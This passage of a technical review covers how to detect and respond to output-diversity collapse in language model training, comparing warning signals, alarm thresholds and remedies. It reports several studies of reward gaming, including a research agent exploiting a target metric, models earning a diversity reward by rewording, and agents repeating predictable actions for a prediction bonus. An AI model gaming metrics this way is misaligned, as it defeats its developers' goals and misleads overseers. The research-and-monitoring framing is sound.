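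The same work found that reward variance had a rank correlation of 0.63 with task reward but only −0.14 with entropy. It concludes that keeping entropy up can't prevent template collapse, in which the model's reasoning hardly depends on the input. The average distance between answers to the same prompt can also miss this collapse, because a model could vary its answers in the same way for every prompt.

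### The claim of 30 to 100 steps

Verma makes the most specific general claim about lead time, that most failed reinforcement learning runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Verma lists falling token entropy, a shrinking spread of rewards, a sudden move away from the original model, spikes in the size of the training updates, and more outputs with bad formatting, but not average distance.

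The book gives no timings from individual runs to support the range. Its catalog of failures lists entropy collapse as typically appearing over steps 20 to 50, but that is when the signs appear in a run, not how long they come before the reward falls. The only lead time it ties to particular runs comes from four runs of a method that didn't work, in which a search agent began to take erratic numbers of turns about 15 steps before the reward fell. But the book's table shows that two of those runs learned nothing, so it's hard to see what fall in reward the erratic turns preceded. The book also doesn't report how often the number of turns became erratic in healthy runs.

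Verma does describe some falls in entropy as harmless, calling low entropy in some runs "productive sharpening". In the best version of the search agent, entropy drifted down from about 0.73 to 0.64 while accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one test and 5.6 on another. Those gains are weak evidence of improvement because each test had only 36 questions, so they amount to about three more correct answers on the first and two on the second. The claim of 30 to 100 steps seems best treated as an experienced practitioner's rule of thumb.

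Other reinforcement learning work suggests that token entropy is not always the first signal to move. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that the earliest sign was often a growing mismatch between the probabilities the training software computes and those the sampling software computes. This finding concerns training runs that become unstable, which is a different problem from a stable model that gives narrow answers.

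*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) started reinforcement learning from checkpoints with different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning, every checkpoint solved between 90% and 93% of the problems within 64 attempts. Entropy then collapsed in every run, but more severely after more fine-tuning. This suggests that the speed of the fall could help tell runs apart when the fall alone does not, and the paper proposes tracking that speed early in the run.

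### A research agent that kept making the same kind of change

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) meets the standards for measuring lead time better than the other studies. The researchers had an agent improve the code of a machine learning pipeline over hundreds of iterations, keeping each edit that raised a target metric. Every ten iterations, they tested the pipeline on related tasks the agent never saw. If the target metric improves much more than the results on those held-out tasks, the agent is exploiting the metric, so the gap shows when the harm began. They ran each setup with at least three random seeds and compared the ordinary agent with one modified to keep its edits varied.

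Surface diversity was the average pairwise distance between the 20 most recent accepted edits, based on changed characters in the code rather than differences in meaning. On a task about tuning a model to follow instructions, this measure stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout. Over the same run, the entropy of the edit types fell from 1.76 nats at iteration 30 to 1.18 at iteration 300, equivalent to going from 5.8 equally common types to 3.3. On another task, 74% of the accepted edits by iteration 200 were adjustments to the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer, such as changing a warm-up period from 200 steps to 220.

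Surface diversity therefore gave no warning. It was also the same for the modified agent, which kept its edit types varied and had a much smaller gap between target and held-out results. The entropy of edit types tracked the harm but didn't precede it. The gap more than tripled between iterations 60 and 300, following the fall in entropy "with almost no iteration lag".

This doesn't show that average semantic distance would have stayed flat. The team also embedded a one-sentence description of each edit with a Sentence-BERT encoder and grouped the embeddings into clusters. The number of active clusters fell by 50% to 70% over 500 iterations. Averaging the distances between those embeddings would have been nearly a direct test, but the team reports only the clusters. The result does suggest embedding a short summary of what each output does as well as the output itself, because the summary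 leaves out most of the surface variation.

Measuring the harm directly also added only about 1% to the running time, since a held-out test took 35 seconds every ten iterations and each iteration took about five minutes. When harm can be measured this quickly, an alarm that moves at the same time as the harm adds nothing. Diversity signals matter more for tasks like writing stories and giving advice, where nobody has a quick test of harm.

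### Why a simulation with fixed accuracy can't show lead time

Pandey reports that the entropy of output categories in deployed systems collapses one to two evaluation cycles before accuracy falls. He doesn't publish the data behind this, but he does provide a simulation of five weekly windows with 100 outputs each, in which he narrows the range of categories by hand.

| Week | Categories available | Accuracy | Entropy score | Distinct categories / outputs |
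| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.965 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.979 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.900 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.973 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.867 | 0.030 |

In Pandey's simulation, the share of distinct categories drops in week 3, as soon as the outputs narrow, so this measure is sensitive to narrowing. Pandey also claims that the measure leads accuracy by two windows, but he set accuracy to stay between 0.86 and 0.88 in every window. Because accuracy never falls, the simulation can't show how long before a fall the measure would drop, or whether a fall would follow at all.

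The entropy score is a poor alarm even here. It's higher in week 4 than in week 1, although 12 of the 20 categories are gone. This is probably because the calculation divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of categories in that week's outputs. If it always divided by the logarithm of 20, the score for the eight remaining categories could be at most 0.69. With a changing divisor, the score reflects only how evenly the outputs are spread across the remaining categories. A developer who uses category entropy should fix the list of categories at the start and keep the divisor the same.

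### When average distance would probably fall

Without a direct test, we can roughly estimate how the score would move from the arithmetic of the average. Suppose a model starts with ten equally common ideas and loses one every 50 steps, while the rest stay equally common. Suppose also that two answers are 0.3 apart if their ideas differ and 0.1 apart if they share the same idea.

| Step | Ideas left | Average distance | Fall since step 0 |
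| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.280 | none |
| 250 | 5 | 0.260 | 7% |
| 300 | 4 | 0.250 | 11% |
| 400 | 2 | 0.200 | 29% |
| 450 | 1 | 0.100 | 64% |

If harm means losing half the ideas, it occurs at step 250. An alarm set to fire when the score falls by 10% would go off at step 300, and one set at 20% would go off at step 400, when eight of the ten ideas are gone.

The average could fall sooner if a model's wording became uniform before its ideas disappeared, because all the distances would shrink. A developer would then get an early warning, though from a change that may be harmless in itself. Nobody seems to have established whether wording or ideas usually narrow first. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the surface form of the edits didn't narrow at all.

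The closest thing to a direct test comes from image generation. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) tracked similarity measures every fifth epoch over 1,000 epochs and saw diversity collapse late in training. The similarity measures detected the collapse, while a common image score that combines quality and diversity stayed flat and noisy. But the model's training and validation losses had both reached their minimum about a third of the way through and then risen together, so someone watching only the loss would also have had a reason to stop. Results from images of cell structures are also weak evidence about how text would behave.

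### How the signals compare

| Signal | Evidence on timing | Cost | Main blind spots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance | No direct test found | Several answers per prompt and an encoder | Gradual or rare losses, changes in wording and length |
| Token entropy | Median lead of two generations for Zhang, with at least one run showing none | Almost nothing, given access to the model's probabilities | Doesn't separate ideas from wording, falls in healthy runs |
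| Reward variance | A lead in one *RAGEN* task and none in another | Nothing extra in reinforcement learning | Falls when the model masters a task |
| Category entropy | Moved together with the harm for He and colleagues | A label for every output | Variety within a category |
| Tail coverage | Often fell after entropy in Zhang's image test | A list of rare items and many samples | Rare items missing from the list |

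The evidence of an early lead is strongest for token entropy, but token entropy may barely change when a model loses most of its ideas. Suppose a model's first word selects one of eight equally likely plots, and each plot has a fixed continuation. That choice has ln 8, or 2.08, nats of entropy, which is only 0.01 nats per token averaged over a 200-token story. If the model dropped seven of the plots, the average distance would fall to zero, but average token entropy would fall by only 0.01 nats, which most developers would take for noise.

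Conversely, a model that repeats a single plot in many different wordings could keep its token entropy high. In reinforcement learning on problems with a checkable answer, counting distinct answers avoids both errors. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this during training and found that the trained model gave fewer different answers than the base model, even on questions it had not yet answered correctly. On those questions, the narrowing can't be a side effect of getting the answer right. The count can still miss a loss of variety in the methods that lead to the same answer.

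Tail coverage is the share of rare items that a model still produces or considers likely. When Zhang trained an image classifier on its own labels for 25 generations, entropy fell first, and the loss of rare classes came later in many runs, although tail coverage should be the earliest signal because model collapse begins with the loss of rare content. This may be because the measure counts a rare class as covered until its probability drops below a threshold, so earlier declines don't change the score. Measuring tail coverage also takes many samples for text. A developer needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an answer that the model gives 1% of the time.

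The compute needed to measure a signal also limits how early it can warn of collapse. A training run produces token entropy and reward variance at every step. Measuring the average distance on 500 prompts with 16 answers each takes 8,000 extra outputs, so most developers would do it only at intervals. If they measure every 100 steps, a fall goes unnoticed for 50 steps on average, and they would usually detect a fall that starts 30 steps before the harm too late.

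## Setting an alarm threshold

An alarm threshold sets how far the average distance can fall before someone acts. Allowing a larger fall misses more collapses but interrupts fewer healthy runs, so the right threshold depends on how often collapses happen and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Nobody seems to have tested a threshold for average distance on a collection of healthy and collapsing language model runs, so most of the evidence comes from other alarms.

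### A fixed cut-off

The simplest rule raises an alarm when the score passes a set value. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, proposes such a rule for committees of agents, in which several copies of a model answer the same question and vote. Patel gave three copies of Qwen2.5-14B different roles (a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert) and embedded up to 128 tokens of reasoning from each. Over 100 GSM8K questions, the average similarity was 0.888. As a guideline, Patel treats three agents with a similarity above 0.88 (a distance below 0.12) as equivalent to only about two independent ones.

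That cut-off depends heavily on the setup. The similarity rose to 0.908 when Patel replaced the nomic encoder with mxbai and used 50 questions. With nomic, it was about 0.904 on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. Repeated measurements with the same encoder, model and questions ranged from 0.877 to 0.888, so the same committee can score above the cut-off in one run and below it in another. Patel also had no healthy committee for comparison.

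The count of "two independent agents" also depends on the formula. Patel used an effective rank, which resembles the Vendi score but weights directions by the embeddings' singular values instead of their squares. This gives 2.17 agents out of 3. If the three agents are equally similar to one another, the Vendi score is only about 1.4.

A distance cut-off of 0.12 would produce a false alarm and also miss a real loss of diversity on the Olmo 3 models, although their distances were measured with a different encoder. The base model's correct algebra solutions were only 0.119 apart, so the alarm would fire before any post-training. The final models' stories were still about 0.20 apart, so it would not fire even though the stories had narrowed severely.

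Patel advises developers to check on a separate sample whether embedding distance correlates with disagreement between final answers. This is an easy way to reject a bad encoder, but it can't show that an encoder detects when outputs use fewer methods, because different methods often lead to the same answer.

### Percentage falls and z-scores

A percentage rule triggers the alarm when the score has fallen by a set share of the base model's score. This allows for the large difference in scores between tasks such as algebra and fiction, but the base model's score includes variation caused by its errors. With a 50% threshold, the final Olmo 3 Instruct model would trigger the alarm on five of the six tasks with checkable answers, including HumanEval, where most of the fall seems to have come from removing broken programs.

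The base model is also a poor reference for later training stages. Fine-tuning alone removed 62% of the Think line's distance, so a 50% alarm would already be on when reinforcement learning began. Resetting the reference at the start of each stage can miss a large cumulative loss. In the Instruct line, fine-tuning reduced the distance by 38%, and the two later stages reduced it by 37% and 13%, each relative to its value at the start of that stage. None of these falls would trigger a 50% alarm, but together they removed about two thirds of the base model's distance.

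A z-score compares the run with healthy runs at the same point in training:

zₜ = (xₜ − μₜ)/σₜ,

where xₜ is the run's score at check t, and μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the healthy runs' scores at that check. If healthy runs normally lose some distance as they stop making mistakes, the mean already includes that fall.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* suggests green, amber and red alarm zones based on z-scores or bootstrap intervals. Amber puts the training run into a guarded mode, and red starts a rollback plan. The review gives no tested cut-offs. If a developer set amber at a z-score of −2 and red at −3, and healthy scores followed a normal distribution, a healthy run would fall below the amber line on 2.3% of checks and the red line on 0.13%. Over 20 independent checks, 37% of healthy runs would fall below the amber line at least once, and 2.7% would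 fall below the red one. Amber should therefore trigger a step that takes little compute, such as sampling more outputs.

Those rates assume that the developer knows the true mean and standard deviation. If the developer estimates them from only five healthy runs, a new healthy run would score −3 or lower on about 2.6% of checks, roughly twenty times as often.

A z-score shows whether a run is unusual, but not whether it is harmful. If every run in the reference group narrowed badly, a new run that narrows just as badly will look normal. So a developer also needs an absolute minimum, such as a number of distinct approaches the model must keep.

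### Adding up small falls

A slow decline can stay inside the normal range for many checks. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive checks. For a falling score, it starts at C₀ = 0 and updates as

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k).

The alarm fires when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k, usually half the shift the developer wants to catch, keeps ordinary noise from building up. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long period of high diversity from offsetting a later decline.

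In this illustrative run, healthy scores average 0.200 with a standard deviation of 0.010, k is 0.5 and h is 4.

| Check | Score | z | CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.201 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.190 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.186 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.183 | −1.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.179 | −2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.174 | −2.6 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 0.168 | −3.2 | 9.0 |

CUSUM fires at check 5, and a z-score threshold of −3 fires at check 7. If the base model scored 0.30, neither a 50% rule nor a fixed cut-off of 0.12 would have fired by check 7.

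CUSUM's standard settings assume that healthy scores vary independently from one check to the next, but scores from checkpoints of the same training run are not independent. A healthy run might stay one standard deviation below average throughout, perhaps because of its random seed. It would then add 0.5 to the sum at every check and set off the alarm at the ninth. The developer should therefore choose h by replaying whole healthy runs and counting how many set off the alarm.

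### How many prompts a small fall requires

Suppose a developer compares two checkpoints on the same prompts, and the change in average distance has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts. Over N prompts, the mean change has a standard error of 0.10/√N. For a fall of 0.03 to equal three standard errors, the developer needs (3 × 0.10/0.03)², or 100, prompts.

With 100 prompts and an alarm threshold of three standard errors, a true fall of 0.03 in average pairwise distance would trigger the alarm only half the time, because noise makes the measured fall too small as often as too large. Detecting it 80% of the time would require more prompts.

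| True fall | Prompts for the fall to equal three standard errors | Prompts for an 80% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 100 | 164 |
| 0.02 | 225 | 369 |
| 0.01 | 900 | 1,476 |

In the earlier arithmetic, average pairwise distance fell by about 0.02 when a model lost five of its ten ideas, so a few hundred prompts per task seems a reasonable target.

Using more prompts reduces only sampling noise. Healthy checkpoints also have small, real differences, such as a drift in wording, and with thousands of prompts nearly all these differences become statistically significant. A significance test can show whether the score changed, but the developer needs scores from healthy runs to judge whether the change is unusually large.

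### When most alarms are false

If harmful collapse is rare, even a fairly accurate alarm will usually be wrong when it fires. Suppose 20 of 1,000 checks are of harmful checkpoints. An alarm that fires on 80% of these and 5% of the rest gives 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms are right.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the response. With about three false alarms for every true one, acting on all of them pays off only if catching a collapse saves more than about three times what a false alarm costs. That is easy if acting means reading some outputs, and harder if it means stopping the run. In general, the highest false-alarm rate worth accepting is

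f* = d × p/(1 − p) × B/C,

where d is the detection rate, p is the share of checks that are harmful, B is what a true alarm saves and C is what a false one costs. If B and C are equal in this example, f* is only 1.6%.

*RESCUE* (2026) did a more detailed version of this calculation for alarms that interrupt robots. One monitor detected 88% of failures, but interrupting the robot was worthwhile only if false alarms occurred on at most 1.0% of successful attempts, and they occurred on 7.3%. On another robot model, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.0%. The monitor's nominal target of 5% looked conventional but was too high given the harm an interruption did.

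Requiring a second alarm to fire as well can greatly reduce false alarms. If the second alarm had the same accuracy and made independent errors, both would fire on about 13 checks with harmful collapse and 2.5 others, so 84% of the joint alarms would be correct. But the developer would miss seven collapses instead of four. Two scores computed from the same embeddings will often make the same errors, so combining them would help less.

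### Detectors at matched false-alarm rates

Any detector catches more collapses if it fires more often, so a fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate constant. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) accepted a detector setting only if it gave false alarms on 3% to 7% of control cases.

The benchmark has two datasets. The market data covers six US-listed funds and similar products around the volatility crash of February 2018 and the trading halts of March 2020. It has 38 control periods and 16 event periods. The recommender data comes from a simulation using the film ratings of 40,339 MovieLens users, with 4,755 counted as controls and 35,584 as events. A user counted as an event if the simulated recommender failed to recover films that the user liked and Mullett had held back.

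Mullett tested CUSUM, the Page–Hinkley test, four other established detectors and a new one designed to detect growing amplification, persistent feedback and falling diversity. No detector met the standard on either dataset. In the market data, of the settings that fired at all, the one closest to meeting the standard fired on 5 of 38 controls and only 1 of 16 events. In the recommender data, the closest setting fired on 1.4% of controls and 11% of events. The new detector never fired at its planned setting.

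This is weaker evidence against the detectors than it sounds. With 38 controls, a setting falls inside the band only if it produces exactly two false alarms. Acceptance also depended on the false-alarm rate, not the share of events detected, so the result partly reflects which settings Mullett tried. A usable setting may lie between two tested settings that fell on either side of the band.

The result also shows very little about language models. Events made up 88% of the recommender cases, whereas a developer hopes collapse is rare. For language models, Mullett only read perplexity values off published charts of recursive training and left the matched comparison for later work. The rule worth copying is to fix the false-alarm rate in advance and report the result even when every detector fails.

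Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, came closer to this problem by testing monitors on logs from 100 failed and 200 healthy training runs. The failures included reward collapses and lasting jumps in the loss, but not losses of output diversity. They set each monitor's threshold to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. A rule that fires when the loss spikes by a set number of standard deviations caught 17% of the failures. The best monitor, a set of decision trees trained on statistics of the training curves, caught 41%.

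By alerting early, the best monitor could have saved an average of 20% of the planned compute per failed run, but its false alarms would have wasted 17% per healthy run. At those rates, stopping runs automatically would save compute only if at least 46% of runs were going to fail. The break-even failure rate for the loss-spike rule is 75%. These estimates ignore the consequences of releasing a damaged model and assume that the developer abandons a run after every alarm instead of inspecting it first.

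A good threshold also can't make up for a signal that doesn't respond to the harm. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small image encoders that abruptly lost some of what they had learned, then ran CUSUM and two similar methods on eleven signals, with thresholds set from control runs. Even the best pairing of signal and method, chosen afterwards, fired within ten epochs of the loss in only 9 of 26 cases, and it also fired on some runs without a loss. Most of the signals, including the kind of effective rank that Patel used, kept improving as the encoders got worse.

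### An alarm with three conditions

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reports a much better record from a very small sample. Wang trained language model agents on household tasks in a text-based environment and gave them a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Under standard reward normalization, the agents ended up repeating actions in highly predictable places. Their predictions became perfect, but they stopped completing tasks.

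Wang's alarm fires once three conditions have been met, not necessarily at the same time: entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and episodes have reached 95% of their maximum length. Entropy alone wasn't enough, because it also dropped sharply in three runs that never collapsed:

- In a run with a safer normalization, entropy dipped to 0.095 while the agent was succeeding at its tasks.
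- In a run that normalized the prediction reward separately, it dipped to 0.094 early in training, while prediction accuracy was falling.
- In a run that trained the predictions through an extra loss term instead of a reward, it reached 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, then applied the fixed rule once to 14 others. The alarm fired 73, 53 and 13 steps before collapse in the three runs that collapsed, and it also fired in one of the eleven that did not. That last alarm may not have been false, because that run's success rate in a later, larger test was 38.6%, below the baseline average of 44.1%.

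The rule detected all three collapses and raised one false alarm in eleven healthy runs, but the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 29% for the detection rate and up to 41% for the false alarm rate. Wang had also added the other conditions because of entropy dips in two of those eleven healthy runs. Five more runs collapsed after the evaluation date, and Wang never scored the rule on them. The rule also can't detect a different kind of collapse that Wang saw in a larger model, in which episodes didn't lengthen.

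The reported lead times also overstate how much time a warning leaves to intervene. Wang measures them to the point where the success rate falls to 6.5% or below and stays there, but performance starts to decline earlier, and no intervention made after the decline began rescued a run. In one of the main collapsed runs, the decline began about 40 steps before the success rate reached zero. A warning 13 steps ahead may therefore come too late to help.

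High prediction accuracy and long episodes are specific to this failure, so the rule doesn't transfer directly to output diversity. But average distance also falls in healthy runs, so its alarm should likewise require a second sign that healthy runs rarely show, such as a fall in quality-filtered diversity.

### Calibrating an alarm on healthy runs

For the alarm to be defensible, the developer should keep the prompts, sampling settings and encoder fixed, and group the prompts by task. For each task, the monitoring software records two average distances, one between the full outputs and one between outputs cut to the same length. It also records a second signal, which is quality-filtered diversity if a program can check the answers and a judge's count of distinct ideas if it can't. The alarm fires only if both distances and the second signal have fallen.

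The developer also needs healthy runs for calibration, and should identify them by something other than average distance. Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold on how far a model had moved from its starting point caught 51% of their failures, but they excluded it from the comparison because the same quantity had defined 38 of the 100 failures. An alarm based on average distance would have the same problem if collapse were defined as a low average distance. The healthy group should include runs whose accuracy improved a lot, so that the normal range covers benign convergence.

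De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, give a clear way to set the line. They studied repetition loops within single responses, and chose the most sensitive threshold that kept false alarms within a budget:

τ* = min{τ : number of healthy cases that set off the alarm ≤ β × number of healthy cases}.

The threshold τ applies to a score that rises with danger, and β is the largest acceptable share of false alarms. The value used, τ*, was chosen on one set of responses and left unchanged on the test set. A response counts once no matter how many of its tokens set off the alarm, so repeated checks don't inflate the false-alarm rate.

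The same method works for training runs:

1. Convert every score from a healthy run into a z-score for its task and checkpoint, using the mean and standard deviation of the other healthy runs.
2. Replay the complete alarm rule on each healthy run, including the second signal, and record the strictest z-score line that would still have set it off.
3. Choose the most sensitive line that keeps the share of healthy runs with an alarm within the budget.
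4. Convert that line back into a separate threshold in average distance for each task.

Calibrating all the tasks together matters because each task adds another chance of a false alarm. If eight independent tasks each had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 34% of healthy runs would set off at least one alarm.

The number of healthy runs limits how low the false-alarm rate can go. If a developer sets the threshold just beyond the most extreme of N healthy runs, the next healthy run has a 1 in N + 1 chance of crossing it. Five runs give a rate of about 17%, nine give 10%, and 19 give 5%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports this problem with robots, where five calibration runs were too few to set a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate. Few developers have 19 healthy runs of a large model. They could calibrate on repeated runs of a smaller model, but its scores may not vary in the same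 way.

After setting the threshold, the developer needs to test whether the alarm fires early enough. De Negri and colleagues warn against judging this by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a failing case a higher score than a healthy one. A rule that checked only whether a response had reached the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, but it could fire only after the failure. They also compare each monitor with random alarms at the same false-alarm rate, because some random alarms will come before a late failure by luck. A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee early warning either. In *Trait-space Monitoring*, a 2026 study of misalignment during fine-tuning, the monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.0% but a median lead of zero steps.

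The developer should write down the thresholds, the schedule of checks and the response to each alarm before training starts, because it is too easy to move a threshold after seeing the scores. The developer should also decide in advance whether one low score is enough to trigger an alarm. Requiring two in a row will usually reduce false alarms, but it delays the warning by 100 steps if checks run every 100 steps.

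A calibrated threshold can stop working when the training setup changes. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, the false-alarm rate rose from 8% or 9% to between 19% and 37% when several conditions drifted at once. The decision trees that Zhao and colleagues tested did transfer well, firing on 20.5% of healthy runs from sources outside the calibration data, against a target of 20%. A developer who changes the training data, the length limit or the reward should check the threshold against new healthy runs before relying on it.

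## What can be done after an alarm

An alarm is early enough only if some response still works when it fires. A developer can change the prompts at any time, even after release, but one of the more promising training methods has to be in place before pretraining begins. Researchers don't seem to have tested a response triggered by an alarm. They have applied these methods either from the start of training or to finished models.

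### Stopping or rolling back a run

Stopping a run keeps the current model, and rolling back returns to an earlier checkpoint. Neither recovers diversity lost before the chosen checkpoint. In the Olmo 3 Think line, fine-tuning caused nearly all the loss, so going back to the start of reinforcement learning would have recovered almost none of it.

There is little direct evidence on how much stopping training early hurts performance. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) remark in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that early stopping may help a model solve more problems within many attempts, but often lowers its accuracy on a single attempt. The study of overtraining gives a rough estimate of both effects. On one of its benchmarks, going back from 10 epochs to 5 would have gained 2.5 points of pass@256 and lost 1 point of single-attempt accuracy, which would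 benefit someone who samples hundreds of solutions but not someone who samples one.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to involve a similar trade-off. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that models wrote less varied stories when they fitted the fine-tuning data more closely or trained on more of it. Stopping early should preserve some variety, but the model will learn less from the examples.

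A rollback also needs a change in how training proceeds, because resuming with the same data and reward would probably produce the same narrowing. The checkpoint has to come from before the decline. In Wang's experiments with household agents, no intervention that began after performance started to fall rescued a run.

### Changing the training data

Springer and colleagues treat a response as the result of two choices, what to write about and how to write it:

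P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z), summed over z.

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and z is a short list of tags for features such as topic, location and characters. R is the probability of choosing those tags, and Q is the probability of writing that response given the tags. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both, so a model fine-tuned on stories with only a few settings will use only those few. Annotation-anchored training is meant to change Q and leave R as it was after pretraining.

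To do this, the team had a language model write tags for each passage of the pretraining data, so that the new model learned to predict tags as well as text. The fine-tuning examples also had tags, but the software left nearly all of them out of the loss, so the model had little direct pressure to copy their narrow range. After training, the model writes its own tags and then a response that matches them.

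The main test used a prompt for a story that begins "Once upon a time". A language model judge labeled eight features of each story, such as its genre, location and main character's name, and the score is the average entropy of those labels.

| Model size (parameters) | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
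| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of 85% is the best of the three. The annotated models also scored higher on average pairwise distance for three sets of dialogue prompts. Quality barely changed. At 2.5 billion parameters, the annotated model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and solved 36.4% of grade-school math problems, against 35.4%.

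The method depends on the annotated pretraining. When the team added tags only during fine-tuning, diversity stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. So if a model has already had ordinary pretraining, even the earliest alarm comes too late to use this method. A developer with an annotated base model could go back to it and fine-tune again, though nobody knows yet whether the method works on models much larger than those tested.

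Broader fine-tuning data is a remedy that doesn't need a special base model. In a controlled test, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on more varied stories wrote more varied stories. This is consistent with the partial recovery in the Olmo 3 Instruct line after training on a wider range of sources.

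### Changing the reward

Reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs partly by chance. Suppose a model finds one correct solution on 30% of attempts and another on 3%. A group of eight attempts will include the first solution 94% of the time and the second only 22% of the time, and training can't reward a solution that never appears. Gai and colleagues call this selection bias. They also show that when training rewards both solutions, each gains probability in proportion to what it already had, so the common one gains more.

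Their remedy, differential smoothing, treats correct and incorrect solutions differently. Each solution starts with a score based on its reward relative to the rest of its group. If π is the probability that the model gives to the whole solution, the adjusted score is

- score − γₚ log π, if the solution is correct;
- score + γₙ log π, if it is incorrect.

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so a correct solution gets a bonus, which is larger when the solution is less likely. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the team set γₚ to 0.03. A correct solution with a log-probability of −20 would gain 0.6, and one with a log-probability of −50 would gain 1.5. Among incorrect solutions, the least likely lose the most, which discourages the model from spreading out its mistakes.

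Gai and colleagues measured diversity by pass@K, for K from 1 to 8,192 attempts. The table gives the change from the base model in percentage points, and GRPO is the ordinary method.

| Attempts | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

After ordinary training, the model solved fewer problems than its base model with 8,192 attempts each. Differential smoothing avoided that loss and improved accuracy on a single attempt, though it was slightly behind at 64 attempts in this comparison. Across several models and five math benchmarks, it beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points with one attempt and by 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64.

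None of this shows that the average distance would recover. A model can solve more problems in 64 attempts just by being more accurate, without using more methods. The technique also needs a reward that separates correct from incorrect answers, so it can't be applied directly to stories or advice.

A simpler response to an alarm would be to add an entropy bonus for every answer, right or wrong. Gai and colleagues found that this can reduce the share of problems solved when problems have few distinct solutions. On a logic puzzle with an average of 1.5 correct solutions per problem, the bonus lowered the share solved in eight attempts by 9.0%. It lowered the share by 6.0% on math problems averaging 3.7 solutions, but raised it by 3.4% on Countdown puzzles averaging 15.7. Rewarding a diversity score directly lets a model earn the reward by rewording its answers, as described earlier.

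### Changing the prompts

A developer can still change how the model is used after training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes prompting the model for several answers along with their probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The software then picks one of the five at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

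It's unclear how much the stated probabilities contribute. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions that have many. It measured coverage, the share of the possible answers that a model gives. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o reached 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. But the original goes in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, and a plain request placed there reached only 76.3%. So where the request went mattered more than whether it mentioned probabilities. Verbalized sampling may beat repeated single requests mostly because it asks for several answers at once, which lets the model avoid repeating what it has just written.

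For the same reason, a developer shouldn't compare the average distance within such a list with the average distance between independent answers. The answers in a list depend on one another, and the score would rise even though the model's weights are the same.

*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* tests two "anchorless" prompting methods, meaning that the model never sees an earlier answer. Its main measure is average pairwise distance. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate pools of 150 stories, slogans or unusual uses for everyday objects.

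One method adds a sentence to the prompt that asks the model to make its response stand out from others it might give to the same task. This raised the average distance by 0.04 to 0.06 and used about 10% more tokens. In the other method, the model first proposes five broad directions for the task, and the software then requests 30 answers in each. Combined with the extra sentence, this raised the average distance by 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Claude and 0.13 for Gemini. For GPT-5.4, it used 1.6 times as many tokens as the baseline. Showing GPT-5.4 its own previous answer and two others, and asking for something different, raised the distance by about the same amount but used 3.7 times the tokens.

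Using five directions could raise the average distance even if the 30 answers in each were nearly identical, because about 80% of the pairs are of answers from different directions. But the other measures improved too. With directions and the extra sentence, about 7 answers were enough to match the region entropy of all 150 baseline answers.

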